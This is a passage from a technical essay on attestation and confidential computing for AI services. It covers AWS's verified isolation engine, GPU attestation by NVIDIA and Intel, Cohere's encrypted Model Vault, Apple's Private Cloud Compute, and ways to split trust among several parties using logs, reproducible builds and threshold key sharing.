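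Amazon's newer evidence is about the code. In 2026 it introduced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that only keeps virtual machines separate. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the main hypervisor used to do this along with many other tasks, which made it too complex to verify easily. The hypervisor now has fewer privileges and can access a customer's memory or processor state only through the isolation engine, which checks each request.

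Amazon has proved mathematically that the engine keeps customers' data confidential, using about 330,000 lines of models and proofs that a computer has checked. The central idea is called noninterference. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are two possible states of a server that look identical to some observer, such as a neighbouring virtual machine. They might differ only in the bank's private memory. The proof shows that they still look identical after the engine carries out any operation that it covers:

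s₁ ≈ s₂ ⇒ step(s₁) ≈ step(s₂)

If an operation set a public value to 1 whenever a private value was 1, an observer could learn the private value from the public one. The theorem rules out such leaks, except for information flows that the specification explicitly permits. A separate theorem shows that operations on one virtual machine do not change another's private data.

Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* says the proofs assume, among other things, that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. The engine runs only on servers with Amazon's general-purpose Graviton5 processor. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the verification, told a 2026 conference that the proofs covered the main operations for managing virtual machines but not yet the management of PCI devices. This is a significant gap for AI because GPUs and other AI chips usually connect to a server through PCI.

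The earlier argument about silent alteration assumes that the certifier has access to the object, and the review and the proofs both address that assumption. If AWS has no access to a customer's machine, it could still sign false statements about the machine but could not silently alter it.

The customer still has to know that its server is running the verified engine. One of the claims in the NCC review is that servers run only signed software, but AWS does the signing. The proofs give strong protection against bugs in the operations they cover, and the design probably makes an attack by a dishonest employee much harder. But AWS as a company could install a different engine and hide the change by signing false evidence. Saidi says that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. This would help them judge the published engine, but they would still need evidence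 from someone other than AWS about which engine a particular server runs.

### Who judges the GPU

For its GPUs, NVIDIA certifies each device's key, publishes the reference values and runs the main verification service. NVIDIA says attestation provides "independent confirmation" that a system is authentic. The confirmation is independent of the host, which is valuable to a bank that distrusts its cloud provider, but it still depends on NVIDIA.

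Intel Trust Authority can combine the checks on a processor and its GPUs. Intel (2026) explains that software on the server collects evidence from both and sends it to Intel. Intel judges the evidence from its own processor but forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. When NVIDIA returns a signed verdict, Intel checks the verdict's certificate and places the verdict inside its own token. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, and the result includes an overall pass or fail and details for each GPU.

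Intel's service and NVIDIA's check different devices, though Intel describes them as two independent verifiers. If NVIDIA's service wrongly approved a GPU, Intel's would include the wrong verdict in its token. If NVIDIA's service were unavailable, Intel's would issue no token.

Intel can also run a local verifier for the GPU evidence. NVIDIA then no longer judges the individual machine, which makes it harder for NVIDIA to give a false answer about one customer. However, the local verifier still gets its reference values and the validity status of certificates from NVIDIA, so NVIDIA could cause a wrong result by falsifying either.

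Customers can also use a Google tool that collects and checks GPU evidence on their own virtual machine, but someone who has taken over that machine could make the tool report success. Customers could instead have the tool save the evidence to a file with a nonce they chose, then examine the file on a computer they trust. Google also warns that a fault can produce a false mismatch in one of the measurements until the user fully stops and restarts the machine. Staff who get used to restarting after a failed check might overlook a real mismatch.

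| Who judges the GPU evidence | What still comes from NVIDIA | What the option adds |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's service | Everything | A judgement from outside the host |
| NVIDIA's service, through Intel | Everything about the GPU | One token for the processor and the GPUs |
| Intel's local verifier | Device certificates, reference values and certificate status | A judgement from outside both the host and NVIDIA |
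| The customer's own verifier | Device certificates and reference values, and normally certificate status | No outside judge, and the customer can keep the evidence |

A local verifier therefore adds some independence in judging the evidence but none in deciding what counts as genuine hardware or good firmware. Checking the GPU alone is also not enough. Intel explains that a GPU isn't a complete trusted execution environment, because the confidential virtual machine has to establish trust in the GPU and manage the encrypted traffic between them. If that virtual machine includes the cloud provider's closed firmware, the bank depends on the firmware even when every check on the GPU is sound.

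### Cohere's encrypted Model Vault

On 16 September 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere launched an encrypted version of Model Vault, a service that runs its models on machines dedicated to one customer. Cohere says neither it nor the cloud provider can see customers' data (Kerner 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). This reverses the roles involved in protecting a model's weights from a customer, because here the developer must not see the customer's data.

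A bank using the service, for example, would run a Cohere program called a proxy on its own premises. Once the machine in the cloud has passed attestation, the proxy encrypts the bank's prompts with a public key from the machine's signed evidence, so the host's network carries only encrypted text. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two versions of the check, depending on the processor.

| Role | AMD processor | Intel processor |
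|---|---|---|
| Host | The cloud provider | The cloud provider |
| Attester | The confidential virtual machine and its GPU | The confidential virtual machine and its GPU |
| Endorser | AMD and NVIDIA | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Cohere for its software, NVIDIA for the GPU | Cohere for its software, NVIDIA for the GPU |
| Verifier | The proxy on the bank's premises, with NVIDIA's service for the GPU | Intel Trust Authority, which can forward the GPU evidence to NVIDIA |
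| Relying party | The bank, through the proxy | The bank, through the proxy |

On AMD machines, the proxy sends a new nonce, receives the evidence and evaluates the processor, so no outside company does this. This is the background-check model with the verifier on the relying party's side. On Intel machines, the service uses the passport model. Intel evaluates the evidence and issues a token valid for a few minutes. The proxy then checks Intel's signature and the policy Intel applied.

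The Intel version may be more useful in a dispute, because the bank can show a regulator a token that Intel signed. For an AMD machine, the proxy signs the result with a key that exists only inside the proxy. Cohere describes this as a record of the proxy's own check rather than a credential from a third party. To convince a regulator, the bank would need the underlying evidence from AMD's chip.

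Kerner found it unclear whether the check happens once at start-up or for every request. According to Cohere's documentation, the proxy checks the machine before each session, and every response includes an attestation certificate. On AMD machines, the proxy sends a new nonce whenever it fetches the encryption key, so several requests can rely on one check.

Cohere writes the software that can see the prompts and publishes the policy that lists the acceptable measurements. It could therefore release a version that copied prompts, along with a policy that accepted it. The proxy installs a policy only if it has a valid signature tied to Cohere's release process and a public log, but a harmful release could meet both conditions. The log would keep a record of the release, but to avoid the harm, a bank that distrusted Cohere would have to examine each release before the proxy started using it.

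Open code would make that examination possible. At the launch, Cohere said it planned to publish the full serving software so auditors could confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. Its documentation describes the code as already open and reproducible. The bank should also inspect the proxy, which handles the prompts before they are encrypted. The proxy runs on the bank's premises, so the bank can restrict where the proxy sends data.

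The cloud provider may still influence the evidence. Cohere lists the system image, the container rules and the model-serving software as reproducible, but not the virtual firmware, which cloud providers often supply. On AMD machines, the evidence also includes measurements from a virtual TPM. If the virtual TPM belongs to the cloud provider, as it does on Azure and Google Cloud, the bank has to trust the provider to record them honestly. So the claim that the host can't see the data depends partly on which cloud the service runs in.

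Intel also lets customers check its own verification service, Intel Trust Authority. A customer can submit a token and receive signed evidence that every part of the service that helped to issue it was running unmodified code in SGX enclaves. Cohere says this protects customers even against a rogue operator of the service. That is plausible if the rogue operator is an employee who tampers with the software, but less convincing if it is Intel as a company, because Intel also made the processors and certified the keys behind the evidence.

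## Dividing the roles among several parties

A bank that uses Cohere's encrypted service still relies on Cohere for the software, on the cloud provider for some of the firmware, and on the chip makers for the keys. It can rely less on each if other parties take over some of the roles or can inspect the work. The table lists six such arrangements. "Prevents" means a dishonest party can't succeed alone, and "exposes" means it can succeed but leaves evidence that someone else could find.

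| Remedy | False statements | Equivocation | Altering | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier independent of the host | Prevents false verdicts by the host | No effect on the verifier | Exposes changes that the evidence covers | Prevents the host from approving its own machine to receive a key |
| Relying party checks for itself | Prevents false verdicts by others | Prevents conflicting verdicts | Exposes changes that the evidence covers | Prevents others from approving a machine to receive a key |
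| Published source and reproducible builds | Exposes false reference values | Exposes a special value for one customer | Exposes software that doesn't match its source | Exposes code that leaks data, if someone reads it |
| Public append-only log | Exposes them if someone checks the entries | Exposes it if someone compares copies of the log | Exposes replaced software | No direct effect |
| Approval by several parties | Prevents them unless enough parties collude | One dishonest party may be enough | Prevents unapproved versions unless enough parties collude | Prevents it if the parties also split the key |
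| Hardware from several makers | Prevents them unless every maker's hardware fails | Little effect | Prevents it unless every maker's hardware fails | Can make it easier |

### Outside verifiers and checking for oneself

If an outside company runs the verifier, the host doesn't have the key for signing attestation results, so it can withhold a machine's evidence but can't turn a failed check into a pass. The verifier can still lie or give different customers conflicting results. Birkholz and colleagues see an advantage in the relying party having to trust only one entity. However, this also allows one dishonest verifier to mislead every customer who relies on it.

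The verifier's policies also have to be independent. Google's verification service collects endorsements from the hardware makers, but Google Cloud maintains the reference values and policies. A customer could send the same evidence to two verifiers and withhold its data if they disagree. This would expose a lie by either verifier, but not a bug in checking code that both use.

If the bank checks the evidence itself, it no longer depends on anyone else's verdict, but it usually still gets the expected measurements from whoever wrote the software.

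### Software that outsiders can rebuild

A build is reproducible if the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same program file. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that a verifier can then compute the reference value itself. If the source code is closed but the program file is public, the verifier can hash the file. If both are secret, the verifier has only the supplier's hash.

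A supplier of reproducible software can't easily give the bank a special version in secret, because that version's measurement wouldn't match any build of the public source code. But rebuilding the software wouldn't reveal a back door in the published code, so someone still has to read that code.

For companies that won't publish their code, Imamura combines two programs that run in trusted execution environments. An "attestable builder", an idea from earlier work by Hugenroth and colleagues, compiles the secret source code S and signs a certificate:

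Build certificate = Sign(H(S), H(build settings), m)

where m is the measurement of the finished program. An "attestable auditor" runs automated checks on the same code and signs another:

Audit certificate = Sign(H(S), H(build settings), audit rules, findings)

The bank confirms that the code and settings have the same hashes in both certificates, and that m matches the measurement of the machine the bank is about to use. It then knows that the running program came from the audited code, though it has seen neither. The builder and auditor must be open to inspection, or the bank would only be trusting a different supplier. Imamura's prototype runs Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security problems, inside an Intel SGX enclave.

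The developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura recommends that customers specify which audits they require. A compiler that secretly inserts a back door would also defeat the scheme, even if the measurement were correct. Automated checks vary in strength. A formal proof can establish a property under stated assumptions, whereas a test that feeds a program random inputs shows only that those inputs caused no failure.

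### How an append-only log exposes conflicting statements

Public logs of this kind come from web security. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, and created false certificates for Google and others. Browsers accepted them because the signatures were valid, and Google had no routine way to learn that they existed. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, which the IETF published as RFC 6962 in 2013. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari now reject public certificates that lack signed promises from log operators to record them in public logs.

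The log's operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes built on other hashes. For four entries a, b, c and d, it computes

h₁ = H(H(a) ‖ H(b))

h₂ = H(H(c) ‖ H(d))

root = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

and signs the root together with the number of entries. To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies H(d) and h₁, and anyone can recompute the root from these and c. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. As the log grows, the operator can use a similarly short proof to show that the new tree begins with all the old entries in their original order.

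Suppose the operator shows the bank a log that contains c and the hospital one that contains c′ instead. Each customer receives valid proofs, but the two roots differ. If the bank and the hospital compare roots for the same number of entries, they have two contradictory statements signed with the same key. If their copies have different lengths, they can ask for a proof that one extends the other, which the operator can't produce. To avoid detection, the operator therefore has to keep the customers from comparing roots for as long as they use the log. The customers need to compare only one short value, however many statements the log contains.

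Under Apple's rules, the certificate logs that its devices accept must not present conflicting views to different parties, and must add a certificate within 24 hours of promising to do so. A false certificate can therefore be in use for up to a day before anyone else can find it in the log.

A log exposes equivocation only if somebody compares the roots that different users receive. Exposing a false entry takes a different watcher. For web certificates, this is the website's owner, who knows which certificates they requested and has every reason to object to others. AI serving software has no such natural watcher, because outsiders can't tell a harmful release by the developer from any other release without examining the program.

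### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the service Apple announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. In the original design, Apple made the chips, certified their keys, wrote the software and ran the servers. It also writes the software that the user's device uses to check the servers. Apple therefore held every role, and it added a public log to limit what it could do unseen.

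Apple records the measurements of all the service's software in an append-only log. Before sending a request, the user's device gets evidence from a group of servers and compares their measurements with the releases in the log. The device then encrypts the request so that only servers with a matching release can read it. To run a version that copied requests, Apple would have to log that version or forge the evidence.

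A logged version would leave a permanent record, but a harmful one could handle requests for weeks before researchers could examine it. Apple promises to publish each program within 90 days of its log entry, or when the relevant software update becomes available if that is sooner. It releases the source code for only some of the security-critical parts, so researchers can't rebuild the whole system and must study the compiled programs.

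The log wouldn't expose forged evidence. Apple could certify a key that isn't in a genuine server and use it to sign the measurement of an approved release. To make this harder, several Apple teams cross-check each server before it enters service, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple (2026) also published a report on its controls over this process for the year to April 2026. These measures increase the number of people who would have to cooperate in a forgery or be deceived by it, though Apple arranges all of the measures.

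Random checks can't protect a customer whom a certifier has singled out, so the design also tries to keep Apple's own systems from learning who is making each request. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is valid without identifying the user. Someone who controlled one compromised server therefore couldn't steer a particular person's requests to it. To target that person, they would have to compromise much of the service, which Apple expects someone would notice.

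Outside researchers have found at least one serious flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Amir's *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026) reports that Apple rewarded Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of a security company, for finding it. The log could show which software was running, but a researcher had to find the flaw in it.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new machines combine Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Google hosts the machines, but Apple alone approves the service's software. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google machines in use, so an unlisted machine shouldn't be able to join the service just because it has a genuine chip. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*,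 say that Apple and Google built open-source software for the host, which outsiders can inspect. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

For the first release of its own service, Private AI Compute, Google instead relied on an external auditor and planned to let outsiders verify more later. An audit covers the system as the auditors found it, whereas a log also records later releases. The two can be used together, and NCC Group (2025) examined the security of Google's log as part of its review.

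### Approval by two out of three

A developer, a bank and an independent auditor could agree that a new version of the serving software needs signatures from any two of them. The Weight Custody Manifest already requires two signatures, from the builder and the custodian. RFC 9334 allows this because it lets several entities fill one role together. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that treaties require several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single party could misuse the power to disable another's chips.

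Joint signatures don't stop a key broker that holds the whole decryption key from using it alone. To prevent that, the developer has to split the key. In a standard method called secret sharing, it takes the key k, a random number a and a large prime p, and computes

f(x) = k + ax mod p

It gives f(1), f(2) and f(3) to the three parties and deletes its own copy of the key. One share reveals nothing about k, because a could be any number, but any two are enough to recover it. For example,

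k = 2f(1) − f(2) mod p

Each party checks a machine's evidence for itself, then encrypts its share of the key with the machine's transport key. The shares come together only inside the approved machine. Splitting the key stops the bank or the auditor from reading the weights alone, but the developer can still read them if it keeps the originals.

Suppose each of the three parties has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. At least two are corrupt with probability

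3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

This is much better than relying on one party at 5%. But suppose all three also accept evidence that depends on the same chip maker's root key, and that this root has a 2% chance of failing. The total becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.007 ≈ 2.7%

Most of the remaining risk now comes from the shared root. These probabilities are invented, but they show how little further signatures can achieve.

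| Approval rule | Risk from the parties alone | Total risk with the shared root |
|---|---|---|
| One party | 5% | 6.9% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 2.1% |

Adding two more parties lowers the total chance of failure from 2.7% to 2.1%, while keeping three parties and halving the root's chance of failure lowers it to 1.7%. A dependency that the signers share can therefore matter more than the number of signers, and a buyer should look for one before paying for a fourth or fifth signer.

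Requiring all three signatures would cut the risk of collusion to about 0.01%, but any one party could then block a release. If each party is unavailable 5% of the time, a release that needs all three signatures will be blocked 14% of the time. A release that needs only two of the three will be blocked 0.7% of the time.

The two-of-three rule also does not prevent equivocation. A dishonest developer could sign two versions, get the bank's signature on one and the auditor's on the other, and give them to different customers. Both versions would have two valid signatures, and the honest signers might each see nothing wrong. The signers could prevent this by requiring signatures from three of four parties, because any two sets of three would share at least two parties. They could also enter every approval in a public log.

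### Hardware from more than one maker

If the chip maker's root key were compromised, every signer in the last example could check the evidence perfectly and still accept a forgery. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe AMD's confidential virtual machines as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. Customers have to trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware and handling of the root keys. This trust has already failed once on a small scale, when researchers used firmware flaws in the first generation of these processors to extract a secret from which the chips derive their signing keys, and could then forge reports for those chips.

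Using two makers can remove this single dependency, but it puts the weights at greater risk in audits like those of Schnabl and colleagues, where each system holds the model and the test. Suppose each maker's hardware has an independent 2% chance of being broken. If a regulator accepts a score only when both systems produce it, a false score requires both to be broken, which has a probability of 0.04%. A leak requires only one to be broken, which has a probability of about 4%.

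Apple's arrangement on Google Cloud seems to avoid much of this problem by using hardware from different makers to verify the same machine, so the user's data doesn't have to go to a second system. For components that could leak user data if compromised, at least two independent vendors provide the roots of trust for checking the software. An attacker trying to pass off altered software on such a component would have to defeat each vendor's root of trust.

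### Signing keys taken from the hardware

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, a physical attack. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes it as cheap, simple and effective against the latest protections from all three chip makers. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), such attacks can extract the attestation key from Intel machines, which lets the attacker forge evidence. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying their attack also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine.

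AMD and Intel don't regard this as a failure of their designs. AMD (2025) said it planned no mitigations because physical attacks were outside the scope of its product, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research didn't change Intel's position that they were out of scope. AMD has, however, responded to one earlier kind of physical attack. Asad and colleagues report that AMD's current firmware runs a check at start-up and records in the evidence that the check was completed.

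The attack matters most when the host that holds the machines is also the party under suspicion. A developer may run its own key broker, check every signature and still send its key to a host that has forged the evidence. Requiring approval from two of three parties wouldn't help if all three examined the same forgery. The threat model that Asad and colleagues describe doesn't cover this case because, like that of *Proof of Cloud*, it assumes that the cloud company won't physically attack the hardware.

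A stolen key also threatens customers of honest hosts. An attacker could buy one server, extract its key and pretend that the server belonged to a reputable cloud provider. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines, so that a verifier can reject a genuine chip from anywhere else. *Proof of Cloud* does something similar by matching the processor's evidence with a statement from a security chip that the cloud provider has certified.

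Both schemes assume that the endorsing organisation keeps attackers away from its machines and doesn't attack the machines itself. A developer worried about its host would need a neutral party to hold the machines, or at least to inspect and seal them. Imamura's builder and auditor need the same precaution, because a developer that kept them on its own premises might extract their keys and sign false certificates about its own code.

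### Secret orders, refusals and delays

Separate companies can still answer to the same government, and an order that reached two of three signers would have the same effect as the failure of a root they shared. Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, so dividing Private Cloud Compute among them protects less against an order from the US government than against a dishonest employee. Other governments have similar powers. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes a complaint that the organization and three others filed in March 2025 over Britain's use of secret notices to companies, including Apple.

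Choosing signers in different countries would help, as long as no single government can pressure two of them through their local offices. A public log also makes secret orders riskier for the government that issues them. If devices run only logged software, a company that has to release a harmful version must leave a public entry, even if it can't explain the entry.

No division of roles can force a host to keep its machines running. Asad and colleagues advise customers who need a reliable service to use spare machines, several clouds or contracts with guarantees. A bank that uses several clouds has to repeat its checks for each one, and a developer that allows this has to trust more hosts with its encrypted weights.

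This checking takes money and time. NCC Group spent at least 85 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, and outside reviewers would have to examine later releases as well. The delay can also be a security risk. If attackers already know about a flaw in the serving software, the bank must run the faulty version or do without the model until the second signer has read the repair. The parties could allow one signer to approve an emergency repair, but a dishonest signer could then call any change an emergency. They could limit the damage by logging the repair immediately and letting it expire after a few days unless a second party signs it.
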